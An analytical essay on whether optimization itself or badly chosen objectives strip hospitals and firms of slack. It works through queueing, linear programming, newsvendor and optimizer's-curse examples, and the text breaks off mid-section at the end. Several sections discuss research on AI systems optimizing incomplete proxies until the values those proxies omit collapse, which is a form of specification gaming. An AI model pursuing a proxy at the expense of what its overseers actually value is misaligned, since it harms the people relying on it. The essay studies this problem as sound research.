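# Does optimization itself remove slack, or do the objectives firms choose?

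## What is slack, and what is the dispute about its removal?

Slack is capacity, stock, time, staff or cash beyond what expected conditions require. A hospital with 200 beds that expects 170 patients on an ordinary night has 30 beds of slack. Factories store spare parts, airlines leave extra time between flights, and power companies maintain plants that run only in extreme weather. After recent large breakdowns, especially the COVID-19 pandemic, critics complained that organisations had removed too much slack. They disagree about the cause. Perhaps any thorough search for the best way to run something removes slack. Or perhaps people give the search the wrong goal, or competitors, investors and the law leave them little choice of goal.

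If a hospital keeps ten beds free each winter for a bad flu season, those beds are a buffer, which is slack held on purpose to absorb a disturbance. Another twenty may stand empty only because the town has shrunk. In an epidemic the accidental spare beds are as useful as the planned ones, but nobody has a reason to defend them when money is short. Either kind of bed counts as slack only if there are nurses to staff it. Occupancy in American hospitals is now 11 percentage points higher than before the pandemic, and *Health Care Staffing Shortages and Potential National Hospital Bed Shortage* attributes this to a 16% fall in staffed beds, not to a change in the number of patients. Hospitals may have cut some of those beds to save money and lost others because they lacked staff, so a loss of slack does not by itself show that anybody optimized it away.

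When hospital wards are nearly full, patients in the emergency department cannot move to them. The department then fills too, and urgent treatment may start late. *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices* calls this problem "access block". It is an example of tight coupling, in which parts of a system are connected with so little slack that a failure in one quickly spreads to the next.

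An optimizer is any process, human or automated, that searches for the option that scores best on a stated measure, called the objective. A scheduling program is an optimizer, and so is a hospital bed manager with a spreadsheet. Their objective might be the cost per patient treated. A constraint is a limit the optimizer must respect even if doing so worsens the objective, such as a legal minimum number of nurses on each ward. Tail risk is the risk of rare events with very large losses, such as a pandemic for a hospital. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. If a hospital closes beds and then fills up, much of the harm falls on patients, their employers and other hospitals nearby.

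### Why slack looks like waste

In *Hospital Costs and the Cost of Empty Hospital Beds*, Gaynor and Anderson (1991) estimated from data on 5,315 American hospitals for 1963 to 1987 that empty beds made up about 18% of total costs, or $546 per admission and roughly $36,000 per empty bed in 1987 dollars. By 1992 only about 65% of beds were in use. The later version of their work, *Uncertain Demand, The Structure of Hospital Costs*, explains that hospitals hold standby capacity because they cannot predict demand and do not want to turn patients away. Congress and the administration still worried that they were paying for waste, and some proposed adjusting what Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, paid to hospitals. The hospitals replied that empty beds cost very little.

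The benefit of slack is much harder to see. Even in England's first wave of COVID-19, hospitals seldom filled all their beds. *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England* covered 11,851 hospital-days between late March and early June 2020. General beds were full on 10 of them, and beds suitable for mechanical ventilation were full on 226, or 1.9%. The figure for general beds is measured against surge capacity, which includes beds that hospitals added for the emergency, so it makes the original stock look more adequate than it was. Still, a manager who checked how often the hospital had needed its last general bed would have found that it almost never had.

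A hospital gets into difficulty well before its average occupancy reaches 100%, because patients arrive unevenly and some days are much busier than average. *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* reports a simulation by Bagust and colleagues of a pool of 200 medical beds, in which immediate access began to fail at 80 to 85% average occupancy and crises appeared at around 90%. A calculation from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives similar results. At 83% average occupancy, with 34 beds empty on a typical day, the hospital turns away about one patient in a thousand. At 93%, with 14 beds empty, it turns away about thirty in a thousand. Most of that increase comes as the last few of those 20 beds are used up, so a manager who cuts a few beds a year will see little harm for some time.

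Some unused capacity really is waste, and none of this settles how many beds are enough. Many hospitals aim to stay below 85% occupancy, but *A New Approach* argues that this figure fits a pool of 200 beds and does not apply to a whole hospital. Sweden's health authority sets 85% for unplanned care and 95% for planned care. It makes sense that the planned-care figure is higher, since a hospital that schedules its patients needs fewer spare beds for unexpected arrivals.

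A little arithmetic shows what an honest decision would involve. Write *c* for the yearly cost of keeping one spare bed, *p* for the chance that an emergency calls for it in a given year, and *L* for the loss it would then prevent. The bed is worth keeping when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose *c* is $36,000, the emergency comes once in fifty years on average (*p* = 0.02), and *L* is $4 million; the last two numbers are invented. The bed prevents $80,000 of loss in an average year, more than twice its cost. But in about 49 years out of 50, the accounts will show $36,000 spent and nothing gained. If the hospital bears only a fifth of the loss, its expected saving is $16,000 a year, so it does better by closing the bed, even though everyone together does worse.

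### Three explanations

The best-known popular statement of the complaint is probably by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. His *Engineers and Economists Prize Efficiency, but Nature Favors Resilience* (2021) defines efficiency as optimal adaptation to an existing environment and resilience as the ability to adapt to large or sudden changes in it. He argues that pursuing efficiency removes hurdles to fast and far-reaching transactions, and that those hurdles had also served as buffers. Besides the pandemic and the Texas blackout of February 2021, his main case is the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing put more efficient engines on an airliner design more than fifty years old, which made the aircraft somewhat unstable, and wrote a flight-control algorithm to compensate. The algorithm relied on a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the algorithm put the aircraft into a dive to recover from a stall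 that was not happening. Two aircraft crashed, and airlines could not fly hundreds of others for nearly two years.

Vardi's essay contains the makings of three different explanations, and they do not all call for the same remedy.

On what might be called the inherent view, optimization itself removes redundancy. The view's theoretical root is Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, which studies systems that design or natural selection has tuned for high output despite some hazard. Such systems cope very well with the uncertainties their design allowed for, but they are hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances, because tuning moves them away from ordinary arrangements towards rare, specialised ones. A hospital that fits its beds, rosters and stores to thirty years of flu seasons might get through the next one with hardly a spare bed, then do badly with a disease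 that keeps patients on ventilators for weeks. This could happen even if its planners had prepared very carefully for a different emergency. The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud puts the view most bluntly in *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), writing that optimization in a complex system "tends to consume the very redundancy that would protect it".

Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics*, add that the point of greatest efficiency is often close to the point of breakdown. A road carries the most cars just before a traffic jam forms, and its capacity then drops at rush hour, when drivers need it most. They also observe that optimization often eliminates redundancies. But they only partly support the view that optimization inherently removes slack, because they criticize how people usually apply optimization, not optimization in principle. They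 note that the choice of goal is to some extent arbitrary, that resilience could be one of the goals, and that the result may vary greatly with the choice.

The omission view starts from that last observation and holds that optimizers remove only what their objectives leave out. If the objective is cost per patient, a spare bed is pure cost and an optimizer will close it. The same optimizer will keep the bed as long as it pays for itself if the objective includes *p* × *L*. Much of what Vardi writes about computer science fits this view. Computer scientists learn to judge an algorithm by the time and storage it uses, and he thinks they get brittle algorithms because they never ask for anything else. *Efficiency vs. Resilience* (Vardi, 2020), a column written as the pandemic began, proposes a discipline of resilient algorithms, which would be a strange remedy if optimization destroyed resilience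 by its nature. The 737 Max also seems to fit this view better, since by Vardi's account the engineers optimized too much for fuel economy and time to market, at the expense of safety.

Vardi (2020), in *A Computational Lens on Economics*, also cites the internet as a success. Its designers made resilience through redundancy a prime goal from the start, and it held up when much of the working world moved onto it within weeks. This is decent evidence that people can get slack by making it a goal. It is weaker evidence that a company could have done the same, because the early network was a US Defense Department project and faced no cheaper rival.

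The pressure view holds that competition, finance and law fix the objective, leaving firms little choice about it. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, argues for a version of this view in *The Security Value of Inefficiency*. He says investors have become very good at finding spare assets and turning them into money, and he lists the overcapacity removed from healthcare among the losses. He expects no market to supply spare capacity on its own, because competitors without it can undercut a firm that carries it. In his account, law matters mainly where it does not require slack. Once a rule binds every competitor, as rules on fire escapes and lifeboats do, the cost becomes part of the price and firms compete to provide the required slack cheaply.

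Vardi similarly concludes that resilience "cannot be left to markets". One of his arguments rests on the "price of anarchy", a measure that the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999. It compares the best outcome for the whole group with the worst outcome in which no selfish participant can do better by changing course alone. They showed that the ratio between the two can be arbitrarily high. The theorem concerns people who share a resource, such as drivers on a road network, so it applies to slack only by analogy. The analogy is fair, because two hospitals may each close beds expecting the other to take the overflow.

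His other argument, that people have to be forced to buy car insurance because buying it is not efficient, is less convincing. Plenty of people insure their houses even though no law requires it. Compulsory motor insurance mainly covers the harm a driver does to others, so it is an example of an externality more than of a general failure to prepare for rare events.

The omission and pressure views are compatible. Someone who holds the pressure view can agree that the optimizer closes the bed because the objective gives the bed no credit, and then ask who wrote the objective and whether that person could have kept the job after writing a different one. The inherent view is harder to reconcile with the omission view. It holds that a better objective would not be enough, because nobody can supply *p* for an event that nobody has thought of. If the inherent view is right, slack is safest where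 the optimizer cannot remove it. The remedy under the omission view is to rewrite the objective, and under the pressure view it is to change the rules for all firms at once.

### What AI changes

A manager looking for savings can examine only a limited number of things. People have always argued over bed numbers, because they appear in every annual report, but few ever argued over the quarter of an hour between operations, the extra day a recovering patient spends on the ward, or the senior nurse with no fixed duties on the night shift. These margins survived because finding them and working out their cost took more effort than it was worth. A program that can read the hospital's records and try thousands of rosters overnight reduces that effort and searches more widely, so it reaches slack that no manager ever decided to hold. Often nobody will have written down what that slack was good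 for, so its benefits are especially likely to be missing from the program's objective. The same program could also look for the places where a spare nurse would prevent the most harm, if someone asked it to.

In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) warn that AI-driven optimization could systematically erode resilience, because resilience often depends on diversity and redundancy, which usually conflict with short-term efficiency. They add that tight coupling between AI and essential infrastructure could let a local fault spread, and that reliance on a few dominant models could expose many sectors to the same fault. The report is an expert assessment from the German computing society, with funding from the federal research ministry.

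The assessment states this worry but should not count as proof of it. It rests on a narrative review of the literature and six interviews, two for each of three case studies, and it describes the interviews as illustrations, not empirical evidence. It offers no case in which anyone measured an organisation's slack before and after AI adoption. It also doesn't commit to one of the three explanations. Its passages on redundancy suggest the inherent view, but elsewhere it traces environmental harm to concerns that designers left out of the objective, and it blames market pressure for the omission.

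### Evidence that would separate the explanations

One way to find out is to run the same method under different objectives. If the omission view is right, slack should come back when the objective penalises failure. In a similar case, an expert on waste-sorting robots told Schön and colleagues that his company tunes its system to each customer. For some it maximises the plant's throughput, subject to limits on purity and recovery, and for others it maximises the amount of recyclable material recovered. The choice of objective affects how the plant runs, but the example does not show how either kind of plant copes with a breakdown, which a proper test would have to measure. The test should also include disturbances that the objective does not mention, because an optimizer that has to prepare for floods will naturally do well in floods, and testing only those would make the omission view too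 easy to confirm.

Researchers could also hold the objective fixed and strengthen the search, with more computing power or more options to choose from. Everyone expects slack to shrink if the objective ignores failures, so the test would be more informative with an objective that counts rare failures. If the objective counts them, slack should, on the omission view, settle near the level where one more bed costs as much as it saves, and further search should leave it roughly there. On the inherent view, stronger search should keep making the system more fragile, either by thinning the margins further or by moving the weakness to hazards outside the model.

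Neither experiment provides much evidence about the pressure view, which concerns firms rather than algorithms. Testing that view requires observing the same firms before and after a change in the rules. Suppose a state requires every hospital to keep a minimum number of staffed beds free. If competition and finance dictated the old level, hospitals should have had similarly few free beds before the rule, and they should be able to keep the extra beds under it without losing ground to one another. If hospitals under the same pressures had held very different amounts of slack, their managers had more freedom than the pressure view allows. But legislators tend to write such rules just after a disaster, when managers have also raised their own estimates of *p* and might have added beds anyway. Comparing these hospitals with those in a neighbouring state that had the same disaster but no such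 rule would help separate the two effects.

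## Does a capable optimizer use up every margin its objective leaves out?

In a reply to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (Edge, November 2014), Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, worried that machines would become very good at making decisions while working towards an incomplete goal. When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may dislike the result very much.

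Russell's remark is a little puzzling if taken literally, because an optimizer would seem to have no reason to move a variable that its objective doesn't depend on, let alone push it to an extreme. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth treats the remark as the intuition behind a more formal argument. The formal argument adds the missing condition that the variables draw on the same resources.

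### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the state of the world as a list of attributes. A person always prefers more of each attribute, and each has a minimum level. A single constraint limits which combinations are possible. Every attribute uses some of the available resources, so once those run out, more of one attribute means less of another. The person can change the world only through a machine. The machine is given a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the person wants, which rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. It then moves the world gradually through possible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

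Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

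In an invented example, revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, and none of the four can fall below zero. The squares add up to 100 and the total value is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total value first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy is only 10 at that point and can still increase, so the system keeps shifting resources. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, the other two at zero, and a total value of about 14. The proxy score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect when the total value starts to fall.

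The proof that omitted attributes end at their floor (Theorem 1 in the paper) also applies to a hospital. Suppose the process has settled while one omitted attribute, say the number of spare beds, is still above its floor. Closing one spare bed would free some money without changing the proxy, which does not depend on spare beds. Spending that money on something the proxy does count, such as operations, would raise the score. A better-scoring state was therefore available, so the process had not settled. It can settle only when every omitted attribute has reached its floor. The argument does not depend on how the optimizer searches.

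Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". In Neth's example, two attributes can add up to at most 5, and the second is worth twice as much as the first. An optimizer whose proxy counts only the second will put everything into it, which is also what the person would have chosen. The hospital beds that stand empty only because a town has shrunk may also be slack that is best removed.

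Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level of value *u*, the set of states that the resource constraint allows and that are worth at least *u*, ignoring the floors, must be compact (here, closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. When the condition holds, every incomplete proxy eventually leads to a value of *u* or less, however low *u* is, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. When it fails, this result does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds whenever further units of an attribute add less and less value for the resources they take.

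Neth objects that the result depends heavily on the proviso about floors. In his main example, the true value is the sum of two attributes, *x* and *y*, neither of which can fall below zero. The constraint is 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20, and the proxy is *x* alone. An optimizer ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero. If both started at 3, the true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, even though the condition of Theorem 2 holds. He also objects that the condition excludes any case where things can get only so bad, although proxies can plainly do damage in those cases too.

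Both objections matter for slack because slack usually has a fixed minimum. A hospital can't have fewer than zero spare beds, so Theorem 1 applies quite directly and predicts that a thorough enough optimizer will leave none. Theorem 2 is less useful here. The harm from having no spare beds depends on how often patients arrive in unusually large numbers and whether another hospital can take them, and neither theorem addresses those factors.

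### What the proof takes for granted

The proof depends mainly on the assumption that omitted attributes compete with the proxy for the same resources. Where they don't, it fails at its first step. Suppose a hospital has ten beds in an old wing that cost nothing to keep and that it cannot rent out, sell or use for anything else. Closing them would free no money, so an optimizer has no reason to do it. Some margins even help the proxy. A nurse who can work on two wards reduces the overtime bill in an ordinary month and is a reserve in a bad one, so a program that minimizes cost may well recommend training more nurses this way.

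However, which margins compete for resources can change even if the objective stays the same. The spare quarter of an hour between operations becomes a resource once a program can combine several such gaps to fit in another operation.

The model has several other assumptions. The proxy always rewards more of what it counts, omits some attributes completely, and never changes. The optimizer reaches the best possible score, and searching uses no resources. As Neth observes, the model also has no uncertainty, which is odd for a model applied to slack, because hardly anybody would want spare capacity in a world without surprises. Spare beds have to enter as something people value directly, with their usefulness in an emergency already converted into a number. The theorems also describe where optimization ends up, not how fast it gets there, and a hospital that loses one bed a year to a bad objective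 may have plenty of time to notice.

### Revising the objective along the way

The simpler of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies is to forbid the optimizer to change any attribute the proxy omits. If the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. For example, a hospital could fix its number of spare beds and let a program economise on everything else. They acknowledge that it is difficult to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed.

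The paper's other remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. At each revision, the designers work out how much value each attribute would add per unit of resource, which the paper calls its sensitivity, and put the most sensitive attributes into the proxy. With the starting values above, a little more resource adds seven times as much value through revenue as through diversity, so revenue and engagement belong in the proxy. As these two grow, their sensitivities fall and those of the neglected attributes rise, until all four sensitivities are equal when each attribute is at 5. Designers who kept checking would stop the system there, at a total value of 20, instead of letting the value fall to 14.

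The guarantee requires that the machine reduce an omitted attribute only where this frees resources for the proxy. Without that condition, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the machine off at once. The machine must also change the world slowly compared with the time between revisions, which is harder to ensure when a program can rewrite every roster overnight.

The person must also know at each revision what every attribute is currently worth, so regular revision works best for margins whose loss soon causes harm. With surveys and some patience, it might be feasible to estimate the value of content diversity. The value of spare beds is much harder to judge because it hardly shows in a year without an emergency, so an administrator could review the objective every year and still keep approving cuts.

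### Including everything but getting the weights wrong

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that an objective may lead to bad outcomes even if its designers list every attribute people care about. They study tradeoff proxies, which rise with every such attribute but may weigh the attributes against one another differently than people do. On the frontier of possible states, no attribute can increase unless another decreases. If the set of possible states is bounded, then for every point on that frontier, however little people like it, some tradeoff proxy leads a strong enough optimizer there or to a point at least as bad.

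They illustrate this with an automated restaurant manager whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and which has accurate data on both. Using better ingredients means serving fewer meals. Some proxies that reward both are still highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

How much a wrong weight matters depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose a hospital can exchange treated patients for spare beds at a constant rate of one for one, and the objective is a weighted sum of the two. With weights of 51 for patients and 49 for spare beds, the optimum has no spare beds, and swapping the weights leaves every bed spare. If each further patient uses up more spare beds than the last, the frontier is curved, and the same small error in the weights changes the plan only slightly. Real hospitals are probably closer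 to the curved case, since the last few patients on a full ward are the hardest to fit in.

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with people's true values in nearly every situation. In one example, an automated system controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings. The proxy has the correct value for three of them but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which the trains collide. Someone who checked settings at random would find the proxy right three times out of four, but a strong optimizer would choose the collision. In a continuous version of the problem, no test is strict enough to rule out every proxy that leads to the worst possible state.

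These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but not that they are common. The proof for the continuous case uses a proxy with a very thin spike at the worst state, which the paper acknowledges is not a particularly natural construction. For slack, the result about weights is more useful. It means that including resilience in the objective proves little unless we know how much weight it gets.

### Shadow prices and idle resources

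Linear programming, a method that planners use for rosters, delivery routes and production schedules, makes the exhaustion of resources especially easy to see. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum subject to limits that are themselves weighted sums. The shadow price of a limit is how much the best attainable objective would improve if someone loosened that limit by one unit. At the optimum, every resource satisfies a rule called complementary slackness:

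(amount left over) × (shadow price) = 0.

An optimal plan uses all of any resource with a positive shadow price, so a resource with some left over has a shadow price of zero. If adding a bed would improve the result, using an idle bed would improve it too, so an optimal plan would already have a patient in it.

An invented hospital has 100 beds, 160 nurse shifts and 70 operating slots. A surgical patient needs one bed, two nurse shifts and one operating slot, and brings in $5,000 more than the treatment costs. A medical patient needs one bed and one nurse shift, and brings in $3,000 more than the treatment costs. The most profitable plan treats 60 surgical and 40 medical patients, for a total of $420,000. It uses every bed and every nurse shift and leaves ten operating slots idle. An extra bed would add $1,000 to the total, an extra nurse shift would add $2,000, and an extra operating slot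 would add nothing. The only slack left is therefore capacity the plan has no use for, and if the hospital pays to keep the idle operating slots open, a manager will probably close them.

Complementary slackness holds for whatever limits the planner has written down, so it doesn't prove that optimization itself removes slack. If the planner adds a rule that ten beds must stay free, they will stay free. The best plan then treats 70 surgical and 20 medical patients and earns $410,000, so the reserve costs $1,000 a bed.

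The new plan also uses all 70 operating slots, ten of which were idle before the rule. The program reserved the beds as instructed and recovered part of the lost income by using the idle slots, which no rule protected. This modestly supports the inherent view, because a constraint reliably preserves the slack it covers but can increase the pressure on slack that nobody thought to protect. The program also calculates exactly what each reserved bed costs but doesn't estimate its benefit, so its output doesn't help whoever has to defend the reserve at a budget meeting.

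### How the cost of a shortage sets the buffer

The linear program treated the numbers of beds and patients as known. The newsvendor problem adds uncertain demand. It is named after a newspaper seller who must decide in the morning how many papers to buy. The seller loses money on unsold copies but misses sales by running out.

Let demand follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. Each idle unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs *s*. If the planner provides *q* units, write *F*(*q*) for the chance that demand is no higher than *q*. One more unit will then stand idle with probability *F*(*q*), at a cost of 1, and will prevent a shortage with probability 1 − *F*(*q*), which saves *s*. It is worth adding units until the expected cost equals the expected saving, which happens when

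*F*(*q*) = *s* / (*s* + 1).

If a shortage costs 1 per unit, the right-hand side is one half and the planner provides 100 units, with no buffer above average demand. If it costs 9, the planner covers demand 90% of the time, with a buffer of about 26 units. If it costs 99, the planner covers demand 99% of the time, with a buffer of about 47 units. The planner applies the same method equally thoroughly in all three cases.

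| Shortage cost in the objective | Buffer | Chance of a shortage | Average total cost if a shortage really costs 99 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 798 |
| 9 | 26 | 10% | 120 |
| 99 | 47 | 1% | 53 |

Leaving out the shortage cost is the same as setting *s* to zero. Every unit then only adds cost, so the best quantity is the lowest the rules permit, as Theorem 1 would predict.

The last column shows something that I would not have guessed from the arguments about wrong weights and that is easy to overlook.

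A planner who puts the shortage cost at 9 when it is really 99 still avoids most of the damage, because the buffer grows slowly as the shortage cost rises, so a rough estimate is far better than none. The table also shows why a firm might knowingly choose no buffer. If the firm pays only 1 of the 99, its own average cost is about 16 with no buffer and 47 with the largest one.

This favours the omission view, since the buffer returns when the objective includes the cost of a shortage. But the calculation assumes the planner knows the correct distribution of demand, and errors in estimated risk can undo much of the benefit.

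### When extremes do not follow

One objection to Russell's remark is that a goal need not be extreme. A program that must treat as many patients as possible will take resources from everything else, but a program that must treat 170 patients a night can stop once it reaches that number and leave other things roughly as they were.

The difficulty is that the world keeps disturbing the number. Suppose the program's score is −(*v* − 170)², where *v* is the number of patients treated. Its average score is then

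−(variance of *v*) − (mean of *v* − 170)².

Getting the mean right eliminates the second term. The first term still rewards reducing the variance, and the lowest possible variance is zero, which is itself an extreme value. A good way to keep output steady is to hold slack in the form of spare capacity and large stocks, so the program might build too much of some buffers by using up whatever its objective still leaves out.

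Optimizers may also not be capable enough to reach the extremes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes produces catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. Similarly, the recommendation system would have done best if it had run out of computing power halfway. But its proxy score was rising at that point, so nobody watching only the score would have known when to stop. The theorem also concerns agents with a vast range of possible strategies, and a rostering program that can only move nurses between shifts has far fewer ways to do harm.

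The objection from machine learning is that trained neural networks do not behave like textbook optimizers. Their internal parameters mostly stay at moderate values during training. Heavy training on a measure also does not mean that the finished model will pursue it. Developers trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to predict text with as little error as possible, but the model does not seek out easily predicted text when given a choice.

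*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) partly agrees. It criticises the common belief that a model trained on an objective will optimize it, because errors of approximation, estimation and optimization prevent a perfect match. It argues that the same errors stop developers from reliably giving a system the goal they intended, however well they specify it. A neural network might therefore leave some margins that its objective ignores, but it might also fail to preserve margins that its objective includes.

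The point about parameters is weaker, because a network's parameters can have moderate values while the numbers of beds or nurses it recommends for a hospital are extreme. The optimizing can also happen outside the network. A firm can use a network to forecast demand and pass the forecast to a linear program, which will use up every resource with a positive shadow price. Or a manager can ask a language model for fifty rosters and keep the cheapest. Even if the model has no tendency to minimize cost, the manager's selection will favour the rosters with the least slack.

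## Can margins erode even when the objective counts rare failures?

The planner in the newsvendor calculation knew the exact probability of every level of demand. Real planners have to estimate the risk of failure, often from records that contain no failures. That risk may also depend on how much slack their suppliers and customers keep, which the planners don't control. Either problem could erode margins even when a planner's objective counts rare failures, and together they make the best case for the view that optimization inherently removes slack.

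### How search finds underestimated risks

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who rank options by estimated value and take the best one should expect it to be worth less than they estimated, even if their estimates are right on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because its value was overestimated, and picking the top option favours both.

Suppose a program compares plans for running a hospital, and every plan has a true expected failure cost of 10. The program's estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2. On average, the best-looking of ten plans will appear to cost about 6.9, the best-looking of 100 about 5.0, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.5. The chosen plan's true cost is always 10, so a wider search only makes it look safer.

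The effect is smaller when the options differ in true value. For a choice among three options, Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original article puts the expected disappointment at 0.85 standard deviations of the error if the three are equally good, 0.54 if their true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 if they lie two apart. Choosing among thousands of nearly equal plans generated by a rostering program is therefore prone to large disappointment. But rosters that differ by a single shift will share most of their errors, so a thousand of them may produce no more disappointment than ten unrelated plans.

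A decision can be sound even when the estimate behind it is inflated. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, a researcher who co-wrote a 2007 paper on the same problem stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate. In the hospital example, no plan was better than the chosen one, so the choice did no harm. The hospital would lose slack only if its managers believed the figure of 3.5 and cut their emergency reserve to match.

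The choice can go wrong when planners know some options better than others. In another invented case, a generous plan costs 6 to run and has an expected failure cost of 4, which the planners know well from experience. Each thin plan costs only 2 to run but has a true failure cost of 10, so its total is 12, compared with 10 for the generous plan. The planners have never run a thin plan, and their estimates of its failure cost have a standard deviation of 2. A single thin plan will look cheaper than the generous one 16% of the time. With ten thin plans, at least one will look cheaper 82% of the time, and with a hundred it is practically certain. A wider search therefore makes the planners more likely to replace the generous plan with a thin one, even though the objective counts failures in full.

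Investors met this problem early with mean-variance optimization, which selects a portfolio by trading its expected return against its variance. Michaud (1989) argued in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the method's major problem is its tendency to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs, and that without constraints it can do worse than dividing the money equally. Equal division spreads the money over many investments, which protects the investor if one of them fails. An optimizer may give up that protection for a few investments that look good only because somebody overestimated their returns.

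Michaud (2019), in a comment on a 2006 article by Mark Kritzman, recounts that Kritzman called the charge of "error maximization" hype. How much the errors matter depends on what they lead the optimizer to swap. Mistakenly replacing one investment with a near twin does little harm, but replacing a generous hospital plan with a thin one could do a great deal.

### Records that contain no disaster

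Estimates of rare failures are especially poor because records contain so few of them. Suppose an emergency has a 2% chance of occurring in any year, like the one that justified a spare hospital bed earlier. The obvious estimate of the yearly risk is the number of emergencies divided by the number of years. This estimate is right on average, but a thirty-year record has a 55% chance of containing no such emergency, which would make the estimate zero.

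If a company runs twenty sites that all face this risk independently, about eleven will have no recorded failures. A program that charges every failure at its full cost will remove the slack from those eleven, because it estimates their risk as zero. It will overestimate the risk at the other nine, but extra slack there may not help the eleven.

Researchers quite often make a related mistake in published work. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, looked at 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two had used a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new policy. They then simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no policy could beat random placement. The usual method still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. Such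 policies may still work. After the critique, one of the teams that had proposed refugee matching developed estimates that do not depend on a predictive model, and used them to establish gains.

Even an accurate model that its builders have tested on separate data can undervalue slack that is needed only in rare failures. One reason is regularization, a standard technique that keeps a model from fitting noise by pushing its estimates towards zero where data are scarce. A model of hospital beds has plenty of data on ordinary nights and very little on epidemics, so it might predict ordinary nights well while putting the value of a spare bed in an epidemic close to zero.

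According to Bastani and colleagues, the gold standard for evaluating a new policy is to use data from a randomized trial and count only the cases in which the trial made the same decision the policy would have made. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for disaster reserves, since nobody randomly assigns spare beds to hospitals and tracks the outcomes for fifty years.

### What a sound prior can repair

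Smith and Winkler propose a remedy from Bayesian statistics, which they call disciplined skepticism. Before looking at the estimates, the planner writes down a prior, meaning a view of what the true values are likely to be. The planner then moves each estimate part of the way towards the prior average:

adjusted estimate = *w* × (raw estimate) + (1 − *w*) × (prior average).

If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the weight *w* is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors, so noisier estimates move further.

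Suppose the hospital's planners expect thin plans to have failure costs averaging 10, with a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 2, so *w* is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A thin plan that appears to have a failure cost of 5 then has an adjusted failure cost of 9. Adding its running cost of 2 brings the total to 11, so the planners correctly choose the generous plan, which has a total cost of 10.

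The same formula does damage if the prior is wrong. Planners trained in calm decades might expect an average failure cost of 6. A thin plan with a perfectly accurate raw estimate of 10 would then get an adjusted cost of 6.8 and a total of 8.8, so it would beat the generous plan, even though it would have lost without the correction.

Planners can also learn the prior from the options themselves using hierarchical Bayes, one of the two methods that *The optimizer's curse* recommends. If a hundred estimates scatter no more widely than their errors alone would make them, the plans are probably about equally risky, and the method moves every estimate nearly all the way to the common average. This corrects well for luck that differs between plans. But if all the estimates come from the same calm thirty years, they are all too low, and planners cannot detect this from the scatter. *Valuing Winners*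 (2026) also notes that the common techniques for correcting bias make estimates more variable, and that most research on them does not examine whether they help the person who has to decide.

When a record contains no disasters, a simple prior can make a large difference. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes at the outset that every level of risk is equally likely, estimates the yearly risk as (emergencies + 1) / (years + 2). After thirty calm years, the estimate is 1/32, or about 3%. With $4 million at stake, the spare bed is then worth $125,000 a year, well above its cost of $36,000. Under the raw frequency of zero, the bed would have been closed.

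The rule also assigns a 3% yearly risk to a meteorite strike and to anything else that did not happen in those thirty years. A hospital that prepared for every such event would soon run out of money. A usable prior has to come from evidence about the particular hazard, such as older records or the experience of other countries.

This reply is good where such knowledge exists. The optimizer's curse then comes from taking estimates at face value, and a firm can remove it with a better calculation while still optimizing. The reply is weak for hazards that nobody has any basis for judging, and for those the view that optimization itself removes slack remains mostly persuasive.

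### How one failure causes the next

Even a firm with excellent estimates of its own risks depends on other firms. Bouchaud's *Non-Equilibrium Economics* describes a simple model of how delays spread through a network of tasks, such as a railway or an airline:

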